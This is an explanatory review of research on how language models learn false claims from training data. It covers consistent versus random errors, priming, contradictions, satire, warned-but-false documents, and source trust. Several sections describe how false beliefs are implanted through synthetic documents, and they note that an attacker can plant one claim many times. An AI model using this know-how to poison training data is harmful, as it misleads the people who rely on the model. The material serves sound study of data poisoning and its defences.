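A model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer a share of 59.0% against random errors. Its preference had looked much stronger in the usual comparison, where the correct answer was ahead in 87.4% of pairs. The share was 48.8% against the single false rule, or 49.3% when Krestnikov counted only answers of equal length, so the model had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood.

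The correct answer's advantage over random errors is modest, and it didn't appear in three smaller models trained on the same problems, perhaps partly because very small models assign probability to answers that never occurred in training. In further tests on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against errors that followed a single rule.

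### What makes an error easy to learn

Training may favour whatever is easiest to compress. A model can store a correct method once and apply it to every problem, but it has to memorize random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so the model should learn it equally well.

The first version of Krestnikov's paper went further and argued that the preference for truth grows as the false system gets harder to describe. The revised version withdraws this claim. With two false rules instead of one, the correct answer won 79% of pairwise comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. It won more often because the two rules split the wrong answers' probability between two forms. The share also did not rise in a second test, where the false rules required storing more and more numbers. Krestnikov now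 treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than something they measured.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In another experiment, the wrong answer depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, so the model could learn to look it up. The correct answer's share of the probability fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. It was still more probable than the planted error alone, and the models may have just been less sure of their arithmetic.

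One false rule was an exception to the pattern and lost to the truth, which had a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-weight model. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. A rule may have to corrupt more of the solution to compete, but the experiments don't settle this.

In at least one test, the findings about consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and on copies in which every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and so on. The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The models were all small and trained from scratch, so these percentages don't estimate the effect of training a commercial chatbot on one more false article.

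### Scattered mistakes and one repeated lie

Suppose ten texts correctly report that Okoro is mayor of Dunmarsh, and ten careless texts each name a different person. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives Okoro 50% and each of the others 5%, so its most likely answer is correct. If the ten false texts all name Frist instead, she and Okoro each get 50%, and an eleventh false text naming her puts her ahead.

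Krestnikov found a similar contrast between a false rule and random errors. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it accounted for 80%. Random errors needed a much larger majority to do comparable damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the training solutions.

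That extra advantage may not carry over to an election. Correct arithmetic follows from a method that works on problems the model has never seen, whereas no method yields the name of Dunmarsh's mayor. But true reports about Okoro should fit with other texts, such as council minutes that he signed. A liar can imitate this too, by inventing an acceptance speech and a first council meeting for Frist. Removing texts that disagree with the majority would catch the ten careless mistakes but could miss the coordinated lie. (An attacker who plants the same claim many times is exploiting this weakness on purpose.)

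If a model trains on two conflicting versions of a fact, one doesn't necessarily replace the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models on short biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. The researchers then tracked the models' predictions layer by layer. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), confidence rose through the middle layers just as it did in a copy that had seen only one version. From about layer 40 of 48, confidence kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on both versions.

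Replacing the output of one late attention layer could switch the answer from one version to the other. The best success rates ranged from 24% in GPT-2 XL to 73% in a small Llama model. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits store the competing facts. The method worked less well on real disputed or changing facts, with best rates of 14% to 43% across the four models, so the separation may be partly a result of using invented biographies. If the separation holds more widely, a model that answers "Okoro" could still have "Frist" stored, and another wording of the question might lead the model to give that answer.

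### Plausible lies are easier to teach

What a model has already learned also affects whether it absorbs a lie. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to teach 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Krestnikov's. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each claim, using 40,000 generated documents that supported it mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from believable recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They measured belief depth, which includes whether the model uses a claim in related reasoning and defends it when challenged.

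Before training, Slocum and colleagues estimated each claim's plausibility in two ways. They asked the original model to rate the claim from 1 to 10, but this rating was a fairly weak predictor of success. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the answers that agreed with the false claim. This log-probability predicted most of their measures of belief with an r² near 0.6, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 24 claims.

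An improbable claim can take longer to learn even though the gradient is largest for the least probable tokens, because the claim's probability has to rise further. In the table above, the name that started at 0.001 was still behind after three steps, whereas the name that started at 0.5 was ahead after one. A claim such as an inverse cube law of gravity also conflicts with much of the physics the model has learned, and learning to repeat the claim doesn't remove those conflicts.

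More text can overcome some of this resistance. The false claims typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and adding more documents continued to help with the least plausible ones. Variety also mattered more for those claims. With the same amount of training, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones made little difference for the more plausible claims, but lowered agreement with one of the least plausible from 80% to 50%.

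The documents' consistency also mattered, as Krestnikov's results would suggest. Slocum and colleagues started with a set of poor documents, some of which contradicted the intended story, and had a model revise them in different ways. Making them more consistent or more direct about the claim helped much more than making them realistic. It didn't matter whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing.

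These experiments favored the false claim considerably, because nobody added documents arguing for the truth. Only the model's earlier knowledge and whatever the web pages happened to contain could counter it, whereas a stream of real news would normally include corrections. Still, the results show that earlier knowledge can help a model resist the claim that voters elected a pothole, but hardly helps it resist the claim that they elected Frist, who was a candidate.

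### How one statement spills into other answers

Training on a false statement can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* using Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of twelve keywords naming colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly scrambled words.

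One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, averaged over prompts X on the same theme (in this case colour) that had no logical connection to the text:

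$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid X)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid X)}\right]$$

A score of 1 means no change on average. The effect was much weaker on other themes, so learning about vermilion had little influence on sentences about jobs.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each text during ordinary fine-tuning or continued pretraining. The text filled one of the eight places in each training batch, usually for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Of the text properties they examined, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original context before training on the text. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and for Meta's Llama.

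Length, readability and the loss on the whole text predicted priming less reliably. A system that screens texts by their overall loss could miss one very unexpected word, because the loss is averaged over many tokens. The threshold also doesn't separate true texts from false ones, so a true report with an astonishing detail could cause priming, while a believable lie might cause almost none.

Three appearances of a text were enough to show the link between low probability and priming, even when the text was in only one of every twenty batches. Putting the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them produced a much weaker link, which is another reason to keep doubtful material out of the weights.

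Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text to build up to the keyword gradually, so that it is less surprising when it appears. A text linking joy to vermilion, for instance, might first say that joy feels warm, then that people picture warmth as a bright red, and only then name the colour. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2 it worked better than paraphrasing or adding the text's logical consequences.

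In the second remedy, Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and kept the rest. Engineers simplifying an update normally keep the largest changes instead. In PaLM 2, median priming fell by 96%, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact and its predictions on Wikipedia got no worse. The method also reduced priming in Gemma and Llama.

Nobody fully understands why priming happens or why the second remedy works. Memorizing a surprising word may require a larger change to the weights, which then affects other outputs too. Priming rose along with memorization over the first five steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. The models were also fairly small, and almost all the tests used one text at a time.

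Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem with their 70-billion-weight model. Without precautions, it brought up the claims it had been taught even when asked unrelated questions. They dealt with this by adding the ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a special marker that the model didn't have to predict.

Neither remedy for priming stops a model from learning a lie. At best, they would keep a model trained on the post about Frist from also naming her as mayor of other towns, but it would still wrongly name her as mayor of Dunmarsh. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) addresses the separate problem of erasing a fabricated fact after a model has learned it.

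### What contradictions do to unrelated facts

Priming adds a wrong answer where it doesn't belong, but training on contradictions can also make a model lose facts it had right. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an old model with about 124 million weights, on 2,000 facts. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to teach it 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing it had learned. Afterward, its accuracy on the first 2,000 was about 93%.

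Next, they trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set. Accuracy on the first 2,000 facts fell to 18%, a loss of about four fifths, even though those facts were unrelated to both the second set and the statements contradicting it.

Clemente and colleagues tried to protect the old facts by changing only some of the network's neurons. They recorded which neurons had received large gradients in earlier training, then updated either little-used neurons or the ones that mattered most for the new statements. They also tested the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the unrelated facts, followed by accuracy on the contradicting statements the model was supposed to learn.

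| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| Only the 8,000 most relevant neurons | 60% / 99% | 54% / 97% | 20% / 100% |
| Only 8,000 little-used neurons | 91% / 2% | 43% / 6% | 22% / 28% |
| ROME | 89% / 24% | 43% / 30% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

No method both learned the contradictions and kept the old facts. The methods that preserved the most old facts usually learned almost nothing. MEMIT failed completely to learn ten facts, which is surprising given its record on larger models and might have more to do with the settings than with the method.

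In the first row, ten contradictions did at least as much damage as a thousand. If contradiction alone caused the loss, a hundred times as many contradictions should have made it worse. Another possible cause is repeated training on a very narrow set of statements, which O'Neill found to be destructive in itself. Clemente and colleagues report a large difference between contradictions and harmless new facts in the run of 1,000, but they don't report this comparison for ten or a hundred.

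With ordinary fine-tuning, the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, which gave it more opportunity to forget. But when the researchers ran LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact, the contradictions still did far more damage, even though the model learned them less well. They saw the same broad pattern in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

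It would be wrong to conclude from this that a few lies can wipe out four fifths of what a modern chatbot has learned. These are old models, and the statements are short and simple. The model had also only recently learned the facts that disappeared, in fine-tuning, so they may have been more fragile than facts that occur thousands of times in pretraining.

If the effect does persist in larger models, rejecting every lie wouldn't prevent the damage, because true news such as Okoro's election contradicts older facts too. Clemente and colleagues therefore suggest detecting contradictions before training on them, then storing the new claim beside the old one instead of overwriting it. People did something similar when astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet. They learned the new classification and remembered the old one. The researchers built a simple classifier that detected contradictions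 with about 95% accuracy in pretrained GPT-2, but they haven't yet built a training method that keeps both facts.

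## Satire, fiction and statements labelled false

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) describes asserting a claim as publicly committing to its truth. A joke, story, quotation or report of a refuted rumour can present the claim "Helen Frist is mayor of Dunmarsh" without that commitment, though its author may commit to a different claim.

| Text that contains the claim | What its author vouches for |
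|---|---|
| A news report that Frist is mayor | Frist is mayor |
| "A post claims that Frist is mayor" | The post exists |
| "The council has denied a rumour that Frist is mayor" | The rumour and the denial exist |
| A satirical article in which Frist loses and declares herself mayor of her own garage | Nothing about the garage, but perhaps that she is a bad loser |
| A novel in which Frist is mayor | Nothing about the real office |

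Fiction is awkward for a learner that sorts statements into true and false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about cities in novels, films and games as "neither". It also separates them from statements about newly invented things, because the famous fictional places probably appeared in a model's training data.

A novel can also teach a reader about the real world. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reviews the literary scholarship on this. Catherine Gallagher argues that a character's name seems to refer to one person but really refers to a type of person, with a certain regional background, class or family history. James Phelan adds that readers follow the characters as if they were real while knowing that somebody invented them for a purpose.

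Discarding all fiction would therefore lose useful material, and developers haven't done so. By one count, about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. They found that the novels mainly affected how the model produces characters, meaning plausible people who don't exist.

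### Why a model might discount a joke

A model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so training on an article in the style of a satirical website makes the model more likely to predict the article's claims after text in that style. The model could learn what such websites publish without changing its answer to a plain question about Dunmarsh. If this argument is right, a model that can recognise satire will automatically discount it.

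Results on fiction offer some support. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), the open model Qwen3-8B gave famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, an average probability of only 0.2% of being real. But the web also contains a lot of text that describes Hogwarts as a school in a series of novels. A satirical article about a town council may have no such commentary.

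The way a claim is presented in a prompt also affects whether models accept it. Du and colleagues tested 18 open models on 3,462 false claims written in 19 ways. They counted a claim as accepted only if the model affirmed the false answer and rejected the true one. Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France"), reports of someone else's belief and hedged statements were among the least persuasive forms. Commands to remember a claim, formal wording and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive.

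These results concern text that a model reads in its prompt. If the prompt contains "My brother believes London is the capital of France", the words "my brother believes" are still there when the model answers. A model trained on that sentence later gets the question without those words, so it can discount the claim only if its weights have stored it as the brother's belief.

### How well models recognise satire

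In an older method of detecting satire, described in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one small language model on about 67,500 real news articles and another on about 6,400 satirical ones. They measured how surprising each sentence in new articles was to both models, then trained a classifier on averages and other statistics of these scores. The classifier labelled 96.8% of the test articles correctly, including satire from websites it hadn't seen. However, only about a tenth of the articles were satirical, so a program that labelled everything "real news" would have scored about 90%.

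A single surprise score would have worked much less well. In one example, a real sentence about a late Manchester United goal scored 5.9 under the model of real news, and a satirical sentence about a man who watches celebrity news while eating cold cereal scored 6.2. The classifier did better by comparing two models, but it detected differences in language, so it might miss a dry joke written exactly like a news report.

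In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested whether models understand satire. They used articles from The Onion, an American satirical site, and The Betoota Advocate, an Australian one, and asked models what real event, person or habit each article mocked, and how. The task revealed that the articles were satire, so it didn't test whether models could detect satire.

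Large models were much better than small ones at identifying the target of the Australian articles. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With a plain prompt, four open models with seven or eight billion weights averaged between 1.7 and 2.0. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged 4.1 and 4.5 on a sample of 100. About half of the small models' answers received the lowest mark, often because the model repeated the article's invented people and events as if they were real.

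Gupta and colleagues improved the small models' explanations by making them work in steps, from what the narrator reports to what the author really means. The steps did little to help the models identify the target of the satire, which often requires knowledge of local politics or recent events. The marks are approximate because the grading model was not given verified answers. In a sample of 50 answers, though, three human annotators agreed fairly well with one another about the targets, and their marks broadly followed the grading model's.

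A system can also repeat a joke as fact without having been trained on it. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search answers advised people to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently repeating an old joke from Reddit. The system based its answers on pages it retrieved for each search, so the error came from misreading a page and isn't evidence that the joke had changed the model's weights.

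### False documents with a warning at the top

Recognition can fail, but cases where it succeeds test the argument more strictly. Slocum and colleagues tested such cases using the false claims and generated documents described earlier. At the top of every document, they stated in one line that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. In another version, they followed this line with a preamble in which they summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts.

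When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether these documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the warnings and recognised that the documents were false, but training on them still raised the models' belief in the claims. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as the golfer turning down a new league or Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.

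Slocum and colleagues then tried to make the warning harder to miss. In one version, they labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", but this worked no better on the plausible claims. They also rewrote the material as conversations between a user and an assistant. Putting the warning in the user's message reduced belief slightly more than putting it in the assistant's reply, but again only for egregious claims.

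On most topics, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated even the documents without warnings as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with warnings. In a separate experiment, the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about this method, synthetic document finetuning, and the false documents were still as effective.

Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to use their ability to judge documents during training, or use it and absorb the claims anyway. In either case, the ability to recognise a falsehood isn't enough to stop a model from absorbing it. The training loss doesn't account for whether a document is true or whether the model judges it to be true.

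### Why pretending behaved differently

One treatment did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues wrote conversations that supported the false claims and began each with a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The prompt set out the false story, said that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training and asked their usual questions, the model did not believe the claims, even the plausible ones.

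The same treatment was less effective in ordinary documents, where an instruction to pretend prevented belief in egregious claims but not in every claim. The instruction also substantially lowered scores on a test in which the model reads a true and a false account of the world and chooses the more likely one.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend causes training to change something like a role-playing part of the model, leaving the part that answers truthfully as it was. They consider this explanation likely but haven't traced such a division in the weights.

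The size of the gradient could also explain much of the pattern. Imagine that a model's score for a name has two parts. The general part g counts everywhere, while the part f counts only inside a frame, such as a warning or an instruction to pretend:

$$z_a^{\text{inside}} = g_a + f_a \qquad\qquad z_a^{\text{outside}} = g_a$$

When the model trains on a framed text, the loss has the same derivative with respect to g and f, so each gradient step changes them equally. Half of what the model learns inside the frame therefore carries over to questions outside it. The table shows the result if only two names are possible and training continues until "Frist" has a probability of 0.9 inside the frame.

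| Claim and frame | "Frist" inside, before | "Frist" outside, before | "Frist" inside, after | "Frist" outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim with a warning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Implausible claim with a warning | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Plausible claim with an instruction to pretend | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With a warning, the plausible claim becomes the model's most likely answer outside the frame, while the implausible one stays unlikely. An instruction to pretend makes the false name probable before training begins, so the model has nothing left to learn and its general answer doesn't change. Slocum and colleagues' results support the assumption that the instruction makes false answers probable without training. A model they told to pretend, but didn't train, readily gave the false answers, although it often abandoned them when told to examine its reasoning.

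The calculation is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such an even split in a real network. The calculation also needs another assumption to explain why the long preamble failed, since the preamble revealed the false story in advance too. Perhaps an instruction to pretend makes a model predict that the next text will repeat the story, while calling the story false doesn't.

If learning leaks out of a frame, training on examples from outside the frame should help contain it. Sutradhar and Roger met this problem when they tried to build a model that would act on any claim placed between special tags in its prompt and ignore the claim when the tags were absent. When they trained only on tagged documents, the learning leaked badly, so they added ordinary questions without a tagged claim, paired with the original model's answers. They also used the lowest of three learning rates, because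 at the two higher ones the model came to believe the claims even without the tags.

Developers could take a similar precaution with a news stream. To teach a model about the pothole article, they could train it on the article along with plain questions about who governs Dunmarsh and their correct answers. Somebody would need to have identified the article as satire and to know the correct answers.

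### From warnings to real satire

No study seems to have trained a model on real satire and then tested whether it believed the articles. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on satire, but they used it only as a detector and never asked it about the events in the articles. The experiments with warnings are the closest substitute.

Satire may in one respect be more dangerous than labelled falsehoods, because satirical articles are seldom marked as false. If a model learns a claim despite an explicit warning, a subtle hint that the claim is false is unlikely to prevent it.

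Other differences from the experiments should make a model less likely to believe satire. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a claim. A single article about a pothole is much weaker evidence, unless other websites copy it many times. Satire is also often absurd, and absurd claims are the ones for which warnings helped. The humour may also run through the whole article, whereas the experimental documents had a warning at the top followed by hundreds of words of serious prose.

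But some satire is believable. One Betoota Advocate article describes a woman who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. Nothing a model has already learned contradicts this, and learning that she is a real person would do little harm. Learning an equally believable invented quotation attributed to a real politician would do more.

A text can also mislead through its wording even when its figures are right. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models didn't retain the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said people had been arrested for arson. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. The misleading wording led models to claim there had been arrests even when the number in the training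 text stayed at 24. A warning that corrected only the number would leave the effect of the wording unaddressed.

Some effects of a false claim may also remain after it is refuted. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false answers to factual questions, without any warnings. At the higher dose they report, the models chose the false answer 96% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the false answers were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after matching truthful training. Further training on the truth corrected the direct answers but not the decisions in the game. A model that had learned from the post about Frist might therefore name Okoro as mayor after a correction but still make worse decisions in tasks that depend on who is mayor.

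### "Is it real or fictional?"

Training on a falsehood can also make a model worse at recognising other things that somebody made up. In 2026, Nutter and colleagues devised a simple test of this, which Sutradhar and Roger adopted. They ask a model "Is e real or fictional?", with a name in place of e, and supply the beginning of the answer, "It is". They then compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

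$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

The model's separation score is its average p(e) for real names minus its average for fictional ones. A score of 1 means the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means it can't tell them apart.

Sutradhar and Roger used 24 famous fictional names and 24 they invented, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite. They paired each with a real name of the same type, such as the Irrawaddy for the Ondari River. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which is about transferring trained-in beliefs between versions of a model, also scores the two kinds of fictional name separately. The distinction matters because a model can remember that Hogwarts is fictional but has no such memory to use when judging an unfamiliar name.

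They then tested 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents that presented one false fact as true, with no warning. The table compares the original model with the average across these copies.

| Fictional names | Model | Average p(e), real names | Average p(e), fictional names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | Trained on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
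| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The trained models still confidently classified real things as real and recognised most famous fiction. Training mainly damaged their judgment of unfamiliar names. The average probability they assigned to an invented name being real rose from under 1% to 34%. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

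The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to act on tagged claims did better, with a separation of 0.842 for invented names, even though it was trained on about a thousand facts. Tying false claims to a tag may have protected its general judgment. The added questions or the different mix of documents could also have helped.

It isn't clear that falsehood itself causes the damage. Training on thousands of confident documents about anything unfamiliar might make a model more likely to answer "real", and Sutradhar and Roger don't report the same test for models trained on a single true fact. Slocum and colleagues also found that, after training, their models rated false documents on the topic they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, the trained models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

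Either cause would be a problem for a model that keeps learning. If the model relies on its own judgment to screen new articles, absorbing one invented story could make it more likely to accept the next. How quickly this might happen is unknown, because the models in the test trained on far more text about one falsehood than a normal news stream would contain.

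## Whether a model can learn which sources to trust

A resident who can't tell from a report's content whether Okoro or Frist is mayor can still ask who published it. If a newspaper has been right for years, its readers have a reason to believe its next story. The training loss has no term for a text's source or truth. But some sources' statements fit the rest of the training data better than others', and a model may be able to use that difference to learn which sources to trust.

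### Tags with a record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with made-up sources. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary gradient steps produce it without a special algorithm. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias, and the random string "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. The experiment had two training stages and a test.

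1. The model trained on definitions and, as separate texts, on questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". For about 1,000 people, the definitions had a reliable tag and always agreed with the answers. For another 1,000, they had an unreliable tag and never agreed. For example, a definition might link abc to Socrates while the answers described somebody who lived in the UK.
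2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each of these tags. This stage contained no questions.
3. The researchers asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

The model answered questions about aliases correctly more often when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

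The training loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of sentence about equally well. It still made more use of one kind, which a developer could not have seen from the loss alone.

In this experiment, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with the other training texts. If those texts were false, a source that agreed with them would gain the same advantage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model this way.

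The model also kept learning from the unreliable source. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition, even though ignoring the false definitions would have helped it predict the answers.

When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two training stages into one. If the result holds more widely, a system that follows the news could be influenced more by a liar with a new website than by a newspaper with a long record of honesty.

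The effect became noticeable at about one billion weights and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 and in a network trained on images of digits. But all the datasets were artificial, and no one has yet shown the effect with the kind of text that real language models train on.

### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation is based on the dot product between the gradient for a definition and the gradient for a correct answer about the same alias, the same measure that describes forgetting. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the answer more likely. If they are unrelated, the model can learn to recite the definition without getting better at answering the question.

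During the first stage, the researchers measured how closely these gradients aligned for definitions the model had not yet trained on, and found closer alignment for definitions with the reliable tag. This may be because aligned gradients help when a definition agrees with the answers, but push the model toward wrong answers when it doesn't.

Training in small batches is also thought to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches agree. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used all the data. But the model's accuracy on everything else fell too, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

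Another explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources in slightly different places and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations as the model answered questions. With the standard word order, the probe couldn't identify which tag had accompanied an alias. The model therefore probably doesn't check the source of each fact before using it, although it might still retrieve only from the place where it stores reliable definitions.

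This differs from the ideal for the four texts about Dunmarsh, where the learner remembers that somebody posted a claim about Frist. A model that learns less from an unreliable source might not be able to report what that source claimed.

### Two news sources that disagree

In the experiment with tags, each alias had a definition from only one source. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used two invented news sources that contradicted each other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For each chatbot, TechNews described one task, such as answering in German, and BusinessNews described another.

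For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the two reports. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its version. The training data had only the two conflicting reports for the remaining 20 chatbots, and the researchers then asked the model what those chatbots did.

| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of test answers that matched TechNews |
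|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75%, the model followed TechNews more often than TechNews had been right. This is sensible for a learner that must give one answer and knows nothing else about the chatbot, because always picking the better source will make it right most often. But the learner will then repeat nearly all of that source's mistakes.

The test only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would behave the way the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive. So a model might name Okoro when asked about the mayor but not use that fact when addressing a letter to the town hall.

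### Famous names without a record

Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false documents seem to suggest the opposite. Models believed the documents equally whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or left out.

Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the model's belief on some tests. The largest drop came when it had to choose between detailed true and false accounts, themselves written in technical language. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so it isn't clear that the loss of an authoritative tone caused the drop.

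These results don't contradict the experiments with tags and news sources, which gave the model evidence of a source's reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeatedly paired each tag's statements with answers that confirmed or contradicted them, and Berglund and colleagues did the same for TechNews. Slocum and colleagues changed the signs of authority in the documents, but their training data did not show whether the people and institutions had been right about anything else.

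The famous institutions did have a kind of record, since the model had read about them in pretraining. If pretraining on ordinary text teaches models to learn more from reputable sources, we might expect those names to help. They didn't, which is some evidence against a strong effect. But a document that mentions a respected university isn't the same as one published by it, and the model may have learned nothing about how often such mentions are accurate.

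The amount of training could also have hidden a difference. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of agreeing documents for each claim, and a source's reputation might matter more when there is only a single report. To settle the question, somebody would have to give realistic publishers a record of accuracy in the training data, then have each one report a few new claims.

### Source labels in pretraining

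Developers can make sources easier to recognise by starting every document with a label, such as the website's domain name. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) studied how this affects how much a model can store. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each containing about 48 bits of information apart from the name. The models could store about two bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights could store the details of roughly four million people.

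Low-quality text can greatly reduce how much knowledge a model stores from good text. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models sometimes stored only a twentieth as much from the good data, according to Allen-Zhu and Li's presentation of the work. Adding domain names to the training documents significantly increased the amount stored. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify domains rich in knowledge and prioritize them without being told which they are.

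However, a source that is rich in knowledge isn't necessarily truthful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the useful documents in this work were about subjects that came up often, whereas the reliable tag in their own work marked agreement with other texts. A website that repeated the same hundred lies in many wordings might also look like a good use of the model's capacity.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on ordinary web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's domain name before its text and computed the loss only on the text. They left the labels out for the last 10%, because a model trained only on labelled text did worse when it had to answer without a label.

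A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens in this way. Ordinary training reached 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Tests with scrambled web addresses suggest that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and that a label doesn't need to be a recognisable name.

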